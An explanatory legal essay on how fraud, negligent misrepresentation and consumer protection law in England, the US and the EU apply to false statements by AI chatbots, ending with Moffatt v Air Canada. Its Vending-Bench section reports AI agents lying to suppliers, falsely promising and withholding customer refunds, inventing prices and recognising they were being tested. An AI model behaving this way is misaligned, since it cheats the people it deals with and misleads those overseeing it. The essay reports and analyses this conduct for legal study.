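# Consumer protection and misrepresentation law applied to deceptive AI outputs

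## How the law treats a false statement that nobody meant to make

Consumer protection law and misrepresentation law both deal with false statements that businesses make to their customers. Courts and legislatures developed these rules with human speakers in mind, such as salesmen, company directors and people writing advertisements. The rules are harder to apply when a business answers customers through an AI chatbot, because the chatbot can give false information that no employee wrote, approved or knew about.

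Suppose that a woman is about to buy a sofa online and asks the shop's chatbot how long she has to send it back. The chatbot answers that she has 60 days. The shop's actual policy, on another page of the same website, is 30 days. She buys the sofa, tries to return it on day 45, and the shop refuses. (Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a traveller in much the same way.)

The buyer cannot sue the chatbot over the statement that she had 60 days, because a chatbot is software. In law, the speaker is either the shop, the company that built the underlying AI model, or no one. Her claim first needs attribution, the legal step that treats an AI system's output as the statement or conduct of a company. Attribution may not be enough, because several of the older rules also depend on what the speaker knew or how careful the speaker was, and the shop's staff never saw the statement.

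### Why chatbots make false statements

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on the conversation so far and the patterns in its training text. It can easily produce a sentence that looks like a returns policy, whether or not it matches the shop's actual policy. A false or invented statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Companies can reduce hallucinations by supplying the right documents along with the question, or by training the model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but neither method works every time.

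How often an AI system makes unintended false statements depends on the model, the questions and the documents the company has supplied. The company therefore has some control over these errors, though it cannot rule them out, and this control is relevant to whether it took reasonable care.

### Fraud

Fraud, which English lawyers call deceit, requires the guiltiest state of mind. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set the English test in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a Plymouth tramway company had told investors in a prospectus that the company had the right to run its trams by steam. An Act of Parliament allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, and the directors assumed they would get it. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused consent for most of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for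 deceit.

The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable ground for what they believed, but the Lords reversed that decision. Lord Herschell, who gave the leading judgment, held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows that it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter. An honest belief defeats the claim even if the belief was careless, although a court may doubt that anyone really held a belief with no sensible basis. Lord Herschell added that someone who shuts his eyes to the facts, or purposely avoids asking about them, is as fraudulent as an outright liar.

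US states have their own versions. The Massachusetts jury instructions on *Misrepresentation* (2021) break fraud into six elements:

- The defendant made a false statement to the claimant.
- The statement concerned a fact that was important to the claimant's decision.
- The defendant knew that it was false, or recklessly disregarded its falsity.
- The defendant intended the claimant to rely on it.
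- The claimant did rely on it, and reasonably.
- The claimant lost money as a result.

The fourth element does not require the claimant to prove an intention to deceive. Massachusetts law is stricter on defendants than Lord Herschell was on the third element. Courts there instruct jurors that a defendant who could easily have found out the truth, but failed to, was reckless even if he believed his own statement.

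The sofa buyer has a poor claim in England. Nobody at the shop knew about the 60-day answer, so nobody there was indifferent to its truth. It seems a stretch to argue from Lord Herschell's wording that the shop spoke without belief in the answer's truth because its staff never saw it, since the judges were dealing with people who had chosen to put a statement before the public. In Massachusetts she could at least argue that the shop could have checked the chatbot against its own returns page in a few minutes, but she would still have to connect that failure to a statement the shop did not know it was making.

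### Negligent misrepresentation

Lord Herschell reached his conclusion with some reluctance, because he saw good reasons to make careless statements in a prospectus unlawful but thought that Parliament would have to do it. Judges eventually accepted that careless statements more generally could lead to liability in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), before Parliament had legislated on them.

The claimants were advertising agents who had placed orders for a client on terms that made the agents personally liable. They asked the client's bank, through their own bank, whether the client was financially sound. The client's bank gave a favourable reference but stipulated that it was "without responsibility". The agents relied on the reference and lost £17,000. Their claim failed because of the disclaimer, but the House of Lords accepted that a speaker can be liable for a careless statement even without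 a contract between the two sides.

There are limits. The law firm Skrine, in *Mind Your Words*, explains that Lord Reid, one of the judges, required a "special relationship" between the parties. It exists where one party relies on the other to take reasonable care over information or advice, and the other knows this or ought to. In outline, a claimant in the Hedley Byrne line of cases has to show:

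- a false or misleading statement;
- a special relationship that creates a duty of care;
- a failure to take reasonable care;
- reliance on the statement, and loss as a result.

A shop that installs a chatbot to answer customers' questions will struggle to deny that it expected customers to rely on the answers.

Most American discussion starts from Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners, and it binds nobody until a court adopts it. The Tennessee courts, for instance, treat Section 552 as the standard for negligent misrepresentation. The South Carolina Bar's *Negligent Misrepresentation* (2021) sets out the wording, which comes down to five elements:

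- The defendant supplied false information in the course of its business, or in a transaction in which it had a financial interest.
- It did so to guide other people in their business transactions.
- It failed to use reasonable care or competence in obtaining or communicating the information.
- The claimant justifiably relied on the information.
- The claimant suffered financial loss through that reliance.

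The third element is the useful one for AI systems because a company can be careless in choosing a chatbot, testing it, or letting it answer policy questions without giving it the policy, even though no person was careless about the particular sentence "you have 60 days". A court can examine those decisions without asking what anyone believed.

The other elements are harder for consumers to meet. The phrase "business transactions" fits investors better than households, and a defendant could argue that it excludes a woman buying a sofa for her living room. Section 552 does not cover a month of illness caused by following false medical advice, unless the illness costs money. Courts have also worried about speakers with very large audiences. In an auditing case available on SCOCAL, the California Supreme Court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. An auditor can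 be liable to others for negligent misrepresentation, but only if they relied on the audit report in a transaction that the auditor intended to influence. A company whose chatbot answers questions from people around the world could argue for a similar limit on its liability.

### Innocent misrepresentation

A speaker who was both honest and careful can still lose the benefit of a contract. Lord Bramwell mentioned the rule in passing in *Derry v Peek*, where it was not in dispute. Its elements are few:

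- One party made a false statement about something material.
- The statement helped to bring about a contract.
- A court can still undo the contract.

The remedy is rescission, in which each side gives back what it received. The sofa buyer would return the sofa and get her money back, and no one would need to investigate how the chatbot came to say 60 days. This may be all that a consumer with a simple purchase wants. Rescission does little for someone who has already taken the flight, eaten the food or missed the deadline, and it is available only against the other party to the contract.

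### Deceptive and unfair practices in the United States

Consumer protection statutes approach the matter from the audience's side. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and leaves both adjectives for others to fill in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces the Act, explained what it means by "deceptive" in a letter to a congressional committee, the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). The test has three parts:

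- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
- The FTC judges it from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or choice regarding a product or service.

This list does not include the speaker's knowledge, belief or care. It also does not include actual harm to an identified person, since the FTC needs to show only that the practice was likely to mislead. The standard therefore depends on a statement's likely effect on its audience, whatever the speaker intended.

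The second part protects businesses from liability for unreasonable interpretations of their claims. An earlier FTC decision gave the example of a few people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and the bakery is not liable to them. But a claim can still be deceptive if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a company targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. The chatbot's answer about the returns period was an express claim on a point the buyer had raised, so the shop would have trouble disputing any of the three parts.

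The FTC also warns that fine print and routine disclaimers may not correct a misleading message. The words "without responsibility" protected the bank from liability in *Hedley Byrne*, but a line under the chat window reading "AI can make mistakes" is likely to give a shop less protection when its chatbot has just confidently stated the wrong returns period. However, the FTC was writing about advertisements and sales talk, decades before chatbots.

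A company's intent or knowledge can still matter, both as evidence and for penalties. The FTC presumes that a claim was material if the seller knew, or should have known, that it was false. The agency's basic remedy under Section 5 is an order to stop, which it can issue without proving knowledge. To collect civil penalties from a company that broke one of its rules on deceptive practices, the FTC must show actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances. If it relies instead on an earlier order against another company, it must prove actual knowledge. A business whose chatbot misleads customers by accident may therefore face an order but no fine, at least the first time.

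The FTC must also think that a case would serve the public interest, so it is unlikely to bring one over a single wrong answer about one sofa. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, but many state consumer protection laws let them bring their own claims.

Unfairness is a separate ground, and it does not depend on a statement. Congress wrote the test into the Act in 1994. The FTC can call a practice unfair only if:

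- it causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Most of the argument over chatbots will be about the middle requirement. A customer usually cannot tell that a fluent answer is false, which favours the FTC. The shop will reply that the correct policy was one click away. The last requirement lets a company weigh all of its chatbot's benefits against the harm, including its correct answers to other questions.

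### Misleading practices in the European Union

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers similar ground in more detail. A directive is an instruction to the member states, which each write its rules into national law. Article 5 contains a general ban. A commercial practice is unfair if:

- it falls short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader in that field;
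- it materially distorts the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or is likely to.

Article 5 then adds that misleading practices are unfair "in particular", and defines them by reference to Articles 6 and 7. Under Article 6, a practice is a misleading action if:

- it contains false information, or is likely to deceive the average consumer in some other way, even with accurate facts;
- the deception concerns a matter on the directive's list, such as the product's main characteristics, its price or the consumer's rights;
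- it leads the average consumer to a transactional decision that he or she would not otherwise have made, or is likely to.

Article 7 deals with misleading omissions. Here the conditions are:

- the trader leaves out, hides or obscures material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision;
- the omission has the same effect on a transactional decision, or is likely to.

A "transactional decision" includes a decision to keep a product, get rid of it, exercise a right under the contract, or do nothing, as well as a decision to buy. Article 6 therefore covers a chatbot that wrongly tells a customer in week three that she can no longer return her sofa, just as it covers one that misleads her before she buys.

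Neither article mentions intention or negligence. Article 11 explicitly requires that courts or authorities have the power to order a trader to stop a practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. Under Article 12, they can also require a trader to prove that its factual claims are accurate, and can treat the claims as inaccurate if it does not. This is difficult for a business that kept no record of what its chatbot told people. The European Court of Justice has also ruled on innocent errors, and its decisions are relevant to the German case discussed later.

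The 2005 text was weaker on compensation. The European Commission lists amendments that took effect in May 2022, and Article 11a of the consolidated *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* now entitles harmed consumers to proportionate and effective remedies, including damages and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. Member states may set the conditions for these remedies and take the gravity of the practice into account, so national legislatures have some room to reintroduce fault as a factor in compensation.

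### Three kinds of AI deception

People use "deceptive AI" for at least three different problems, and the tests above apply to each of them differently.

- A false output is a false statement that the AI system generates in use, like the 60-day answer.
- A false claim about an AI product comes from the company selling it. An example would be an advertisement promising that a chatbot's tax advice is 99% accurate, when nobody has measured it.
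- A hidden design choice is a decision that changes a system's answers without users knowing, such as an instruction to recommend sofas from manufacturers that pay for the favour.

False claims about products are the easiest for the law to handle, because people wrote them and older advertising cases apply directly. The FTC regards an advertisement as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for an objective claim, so the agency need not prove a chatbot's true accuracy. People also make hidden design choices, and internal documents may record what they wanted. These cases are harder because every answer the chatbot gives may be true. It may recommend a sofa that is in fact good, for example, and the case then rests on what the company left out. Article 7 of the EU directive covers a trader's failure to reveal the commercial intent of a practice, and the FTC's test also covers omissions.

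Of the three problems, false outputs are the one the older law did not anticipate. They often occur alongside the other two, so regulators can choose which problem to pursue. An agency that doubts it can hold a company responsible for what a chatbot told one customer may find it simpler to pursue the company for advertising the chatbot as reliable.

### Developers and deployers

The sofa shop is a deployer, which is a business that uses an AI system to serve its own customers. A developer builds the AI model or offers it to the public as a general service. A company can be both, as when an AI firm uses its own chatbot to answer subscribers' billing questions.

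Deployers are the easier party to hold liable under nearly every test. The shop has a contract with the buyer, so the buyer can ask a court to undo it. The shop also knows its own returns policy, and the chatbot's statement was about the shop's product, on the shop's website, to a person deciding whether to buy. The European Union defines a commercial practice as conduct or communication by a trader that is "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product", and the 60-day answer easily fits that definition.

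Suppose the same woman had asked a general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and received the same wrong answer. The developer sells no sofas and has probably never heard of the shop. It could argue, as the auditors did in California, that it did not intend to influence this purchase. It could also argue that a remark about another company's returns policy does not promote anything of its own. Her best reply is that the developer does supply a product, the chatbot, and that this product consists of answers. The EU definition of a product includes digital services, and the directive applies before, during and after a transaction. On that reading, a false answer could be a practice connected with the supply of the chatbot itself. She would still need to show that the answer affected a transactional decision about a product, and the decision she made was about a sofa rather than the chatbot.

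## Fraud: an AI seller that lies without a human knowing

The sofa shop's chatbot gave its wrong answer by accident. A fraud claim looks more promising when an AI system produces a false statement while its own working text records the truth. The clearest examples come from tests of AI agents, which can answer questions and also take actions such as sending emails, ordering stock and paying bills. If a company lets an agent run a business, the agent may mislead a customer when no employee is looking.

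### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, built a test of this kind called *Vending-Bench 2*. It puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Some suppliers try to exploit it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

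The model's standing instructions, or system prompt, name it Charles Paxton and give it a job at a fictional company, Vendings and Stuff, that will offer no help. They also make its bank balance at the end of the year the only thing that counts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, also quotes a line giving the model "full agency" and expecting it "to do what it takes to maximize profits". These phrases neither tell the model to lie nor discourage it from lying.

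Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,017.59, a record when Anthropic released it in February 2026. The journalist Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a simulated customer called Bonnie had bought an out-of-date Snickers bar. The model told her she would get her $3.50 back but did not send the money. Anthropic published part of the model's later reasoning text, the working it writes out before it acts, which begins: "I told Bonnie I'd refund her but I actually didn't send the payment."

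The model first writes that it could tell Bonnie the payment has gone through, then rejects this as dishonest. It next suggests not replying, because "she'll probably give up", and then paying after all, because answering more emails would cost more than $3.50 in time. It ends by skipping the refund. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon's findings, reports that the model's review of the year listed "refund avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

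The model also made false statements to suppliers. It told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had been buying from competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%.

Later models have varied a good deal. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found price-fixing but no deception of this sort. In Andon's June test, Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a competitor's lower quote as a bargaining tactic, which Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) classes as a lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from September, found that all three deceived suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. Thirteen steps later it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, the discounted price its existing supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the invented price. Opus 5.5 also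 refused refunds to customers, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. But GPT-6 Astra, which leads Andon's table with about $15,500, never lied, so a model can do well on this test without deceiving anyone.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text available to it as it wrote) or its reasoning text shows that it made the figure up on purpose.

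### What the simulation leaves out

No real person lost $3.50, and the prompt pushed the model towards profit. Anthropic calls the prompt's wording unusually direct and is unsure how much it contributed to the model's behaviour. The models also show signs of recognising the test. Manthorpe reports that Andon's researchers thought Opus 4.6 had probably worked out that it was in a simulation. Fable 5's reasoning text justified skipping a payment with the words "customers are part of the simulation anyway". *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a newer Fable model that took customers' complaints for exam questions.

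A model that deceives imaginary customers may treat real ones better, so these results don't show how often an AI running a real shop would lie. But the legal problem arises even if such lies are rare, and agents have begun to run real businesses. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon's agents were running shops and cafés without a human decision-maker. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a later experiment in which three models ran 15 small companies with real money and no human help, and all 15 companies lost money.

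### Applying the elements of fraud

Suppose that Vendings and Stuff is a real company, that Bonnie is a real customer, and that nobody at the company has read the agent's emails or reasoning text.

The first element is a false statement by the defendant. The email was sent on the company's behalf and concerned the company's own machine, so the company would struggle to deny making the statement. Whether the statement was false is harder to say, because English courts since *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885) have treated a promise as a statement about the speaker's present intention, which is false only if the speaker did not mean to keep the promise when making it. The reasoning that Anthropic published dates from after the promise and is consistent with a model that "meant" to pay Bonnie and later broke the promise.

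Bonnie would have a better case if the model had sent the message that it considered and rejected, telling her that the payment had gone through. That would be a false statement of fact, with the truth recorded in the model's own text. The rest of this discussion assumes that it sent that message. (The supplier needs no such assumption, because the claim about exclusive orders was false from the start.)

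Materiality, reliance and loss are then easy to establish. The message was material because it concerned money that Bonnie wanted back. She relied on it by stopping her messages and not disputing the card payment, her belief in it was reasonable, and she lost $3.50.

The claim fails on the two elements that concern the speaker's mind. Nobody at Vendings and Stuff knew that the message was false, and nobody wanted Bonnie to rely on it, since nobody there had heard of her. The tramway directors in *Derry v Peek* escaped liability because they honestly, though carelessly, believed what they said. The directors of Vendings and Stuff had no belief about Bonnie's refund at all. Only the software's text contains anything resembling a guilty mind, and software cannot be a defendant.

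Bonnie can recover her $3.50 without proving fraud, because she has an ordinary claim over a bad chocolate bar, but a fraud claim would give her more. English courts make a fraudster pay for all the loss that flows directly from the deceit, including unforeseeable loss, and they do not let a company exclude liability for its own fraud by contract. Many US states also allow punitive damages. For larger sums, these advantages make it worth looking for a way to establish fraud even though no human knew about the lie.

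### Treating the software as an employee

If a human clerk had sent Bonnie the same message, the company would be liable even though its directors knew nothing. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a widow into signing her cottages over to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, although the partners were innocent and only the clerk had profited. Bonnie's lawyer would argue that a company that replaces its clerk with an AI agent should be liable too.

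But this rule applies only if a person has committed a wrong. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) says in its commentary that a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is instead an instrument of the person who uses it. On that view, the company is responsible for sending the email, just as it would be for posting a letter, but it does not acquire a guilty mind from the program.

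The reason behind the employee rule still fits software fairly well. In *Hern v Nichols*, decided around 1700, Chief Justice Holt reasoned that someone has to bear the loss from a deceit, and that it should be the person who put trust in the deceiver rather than a stranger. Vendings and Stuff chose the agent, gave it control of the refunds, and kept the money.

A court that accepted this argument would still have to decide what it means for software to know something. Andon's rule for identifying lies is one possible test. It works for the invented soda price but may cover too much. Suppose the sofa shop had given its chatbot the correct returns policy and the chatbot still answered 60 days. The answer would count as a lie because the correct figure was in the context window, even though the model may only have misread it. A court could also require evidence from the model's reasoning text,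 but the company holds that text, and a company that deleted it or never recorded it would be harder to sue.

### Adding up what the staff knew

Knowledge in a large company is often split among its employees. An accounts clerk at Vendings and Stuff might notice that the company has paid no refunds all year, while a manager elsewhere has seen the agent promise them. Neither knows that any particular message is false.

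English law does not find fraud by combining an agent's false statement with the principal's knowledge of the facts. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent told the buyers of a bungalow that a building society would lend a good sum on it. He did not know that the foundations were bad. The owner knew, but he had not authorised the statement or known that the agent would make it. The Court of Appeal treated both men as honest and found no fraud.

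American courts have been more willing to combine different employees' knowledge in some settings. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to do this when deciding whether a bank had wilfully failed to report large cash withdrawals. That case was about a statutory reporting duty. In a securities fraud case, *Southland v INSpire* (2004), another appeals court looked for an individual official who had made or approved the statement with the necessary state of mind. A third court was a little less strict in *Makor v Tellabs* (2008). It reasoned that if a carmaker announced sales of a million vehicles when it had sold none, somebody senior must have known, even if the claimant could not say who. That inference is much harder to draw from a refund email to one customer.

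Pooling the human staff's knowledge would not help Bonnie much, even under a generous rule, because together they have only a suspicion. The message to her and the decision not to pay exist only in the software's records.

### Recklessness in using a system that lies

Another approach looks at the person who decided to use the agent. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report that Opus 4.6 had lied to customers about refunds in a test. Anthropic also cautions developers to be more careful than before with prompts that tell the model to maximise one narrow measure of success. Suppose a manager at Vendings and Stuff read this, wrote such a prompt anyway and arranged no check on refunds. Bonnie could argue that he did not care whether the agent's messages were true.

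Lord Herschell's test, however, concerned indifference to whether a particular statement was true. The manager was indifferent to the truth of thousands of future messages, most of which would probably be accurate. Every employer knows that some member of staff will eventually lie to a customer, but that knowledge does not make hiring staff fraudulent. When an employee does lie, the manager's state of mind seldom decides the case, because the company is liable for the employee's deceit anyway.

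The argument is stronger when the manager's knowledge is more specific. Many complaints about missing refunds from his own machine are better evidence than a general warning about a model. Bonnie could also point out that the company could easily have compared the refund emails with its bank statement, or had ordinary software pay small refunds automatically. These precautions would matter most in Massachusetts, which takes a stricter view of recklessness.

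The manager's best answer is that he could learn little about his own business from a simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), an article on another Claude model that invented bids from suppliers, makes the same point about live systems. A manager who has seen his own agent lie and leaves it running would therefore probably count as reckless, but one who has only read about a test probably would not.

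### Failing to correct a known falsehood

Fraud becomes easier to establish once a human finds out that the AI's statement was false. Lord Blackburn said in *Brownlie v Campbell* (1880) that someone who makes a statement honestly, and then discovers that it is false, cannot honestly stay silent while the other side keeps relying on it. The Court of Appeal applied a similar principle in *With v O'Flanagan* (1936). A doctor had truthfully described the income of his practice to a buyer. He then fell ill, most of the patients left, and he let the sale go ahead without telling the buyer. The court held that the buyer could undo the contract.

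Suppose Bonnie writes again and an employee reads the exchange, sees that no payment was sent, and decides to do nothing. A person now knows the truth and is letting her rely on a falsehood. This is close to an ordinary fraud claim and requires no theory about the software's mind, but it covers only what happens after the employee's discovery. If the deadline for disputing the card payment had already passed, the employee's silence may have caused her no loss.

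This rule also gives companies an incentive not to monitor their AI sellers. Andon Labs said in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its network of real vending machines was small enough for staff to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. A business that watches this closely will learn about false statements and have to correct them, whereas if nobody reads the emails, it won't learn about them until someone complains. Lord Herschell's warning about people who shut their eyes applies to deliberate avoidance, but an owner can usually say that he automated the shop to save wages.

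### The programmer's state of mind: Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract case rather than a fraud case, Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, had to decide whose knowledge counts when software acts alone. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program written by B2C2's owner, Maxime Boonen. According to Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*, he included "deep prices" that would make trading worthwhile for B2C2 even in uncertain market conditions.

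In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut its platform off from outside market data. The platform began automatically closing other customers' positions, and their orders were filled at B2C2's deep prices, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued unilateral mistake, a rule that can release one party from a contract if it made a serious mistake and the other party knew. But programs on both sides had made the contracts, and no human at B2C2 was watching.

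According to the law firm WongPartnership, the majority asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. The court considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the contract was made, while the trial judge had considered only the time of writing. Boonen had included the prices to protect B2C2, not to set a trap, so the defence failed. Fountain Court (2020), a set of barristers' chambers, notes that four judges formed the majority. The fifth, Lord Mance, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine undo them.

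The majority was dealing with a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen the deep prices, so it made sense to ask why he chose them. Nobody wrote an instruction telling Opus 4.6 to keep Bonnie's $3.50. Anthropic trained the model by adjusting a huge number of numerical values until its outputs improved, and the deployer then added a prompt in ordinary English. If the prompt's author counts as the programmer, he knew about the profit target but not the refund. Anthropic's engineers knew, after the test, that the model sometimes deceived customers, but they had never heard of this customer. A court would therefore probably not find guilty knowledge in either.

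The court's longer time period would help Bonnie somewhat, because it would include anything the company learned from complaints after it switched the agent on. Lord Mance's approach is easier to apply to a trained model. Any honest person at Vendings and Stuff who read the emails would see that the company owed her money. But Lord Mance was deciding whether to reverse a trade, and a court may want more than hindsight before it calls a company fraudulent.

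### Should the law still ask about intent?

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued that tests of intent stop working when a machine-learning system makes decisions that its creators and users can neither predict nor explain. There may be no human intention to find, and the system's behaviour is poor evidence of what its users wanted. He proposed a sliding scale, under which courts would keep the usual tests where people supervise a system closely and can see how it works, and relax them where the system is more autonomous or harder to understand.

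Bonnie's case only partly fits this diagnosis. The model's text gives a readable account of why it skipped the refund, but her claim fails anyway because no person knew of the lie. It would fail for the same reason if the system were perfectly transparent. Bathaee's defenders could reply that the text may not show what drove the decision. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that models gave plausible explanations that left out cues which had changed their answers. Even so, Bonnie's claim fails mainly because of the system's autonomy, and opacity is a secondary problem.

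Other researchers would infer intent from behaviour. Ward and colleagues, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), offer a formal definition of deception for AI systems. One agent deceives another about a proposition if:

- the first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision;
- the second agent believes the proposition, and it is false;
- the first agent does not believe it.

They define belief and intention through conduct, without any claim about consciousness. Roughly, an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed that the thing was true, and it intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one course of action over another. A researcher can test for such a reason by changing the situation, for example by making the supplier certain to cut its price anyway and checking whether the model still claims to buy exclusively from it. If the model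 drops the claim whenever the discount doesn't depend on it, the discount was probably the reason for the claim. This test separates a strategic lie from a hallucination better than Andon's rule does, because it does not treat every misread document as a deception.

Legal scholars have begun to build on similar ideas. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, under this approach, who answers for a system's conduct does not depend on whether the system is a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests a legal fiction for tracing culpability through systems that act independently but are not legal persons. O'Keefe et al. (2025) go further and would place legal duties directly on AI agents, a change they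 compare to the invention of the corporation as a legal person.

A definition of intent built for research may be too weak a standard for fraud. Courts attach heavy consequences to a guilty mind because they think the person deserves blame, and it is not obvious that a pattern of purposeful outputs deserves any. Intent in the software also does not establish intent in the company. A court would still need something like the employee rule to connect the two. Without it, executives might blame the machine, a defence that some state statutes now restrict. A test with many factors would also leave companies unsure whether their software had "intended" anything until a judge applied it.

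Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, take the opposite view. They argue that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, so a rule that depends on intention might give immunity to the people who use them. They would instead apply objective standards, which measure conduct against what the law expects of a reasonable person, regardless of what anyone was thinking. They place responsibility on people and companies because they do not regard the programs themselves as responsible actors. In Bonnie's case, the question would be how Vendings and Stuff chose, instructed and supervised its agent, rather than whether anyone had a guilty mind.

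That would probably give Bonnie a remedy, but it is doubtful whether the remedy should be called fraud. Punitive damages and unlimited liability for direct losses are meant for people who cheat. If a company faces them because it tested its software badly, fraud becomes a harsher version of negligence. If the company pays only ordinary compensation, Bonnie didn't need a fraud claim, because she could have sued for careless statements from the start.

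## Negligent misrepresentation: Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer can win a claim over a careless statement without showing that anyone knew it was false. Jake Moffatt won such a claim against Air Canada in February 2024, over an answer from the airline's website chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, awarded C$650.88. Lawyers still begin with this case when they discuss a company's liability for its chatbot, although the tribunal heard almost nothing about how the chatbot worked.

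### The chatbot's answer about bereavement fares

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the chatbot's reply that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could get the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline's policy ruled out requests made after travel was complete.

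Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and an employee put the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. The refund application went in on 17 November, the day before the flight home. (The journey was therefore not yet complete, but the tribunal did not discuss this.)

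Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt claimed C$880.

### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the phrase "negligent misrepresentation". Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated the complaint as one and took the elements from a Supreme Court of Canada decision, *Queen v Cognos* (1993). He found all five:

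- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer.
- The chatbot's statement was inaccurate. It contradicted the airline's own policy page.
- Air Canada made the statement negligently, because it did not take reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. A customer has no way to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.
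- The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare.

The "special relationship" that Lord Reid required in *Hedley Byrne* took Rivers one sentence. The third element is the doubtful one.

### Whose statement it was

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

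Later accounts often attribute the separate-entity theory to Air Canada, but it was Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument. The argument Air Canada actually made is no better, since it would also excuse a company from responsibility for its telephone staff's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among private-law specialists that also includes Daly (2024), law lecturer Barry Allan guessed that the argument came from English defamation cases, which held that Google is not responsible for search results it produces without human intervention. But search results mostly repeat what other people have published, while this chatbot was describing Air Canada's own fares.

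Most commentators agree with Rivers on attribution. On the same mailing list, in the thread *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* with Enman-Beech (2024), the barrister Matthew Hoyle replied that the airline would lose even if the chatbot were a legal person. He reasoned that Air Canada had given the chatbot apparent authority to answer customers by putting it on the website, as it would a human agent in a live chat. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman points out that courts settled much of this before chatbots existed. In *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972), for example, a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

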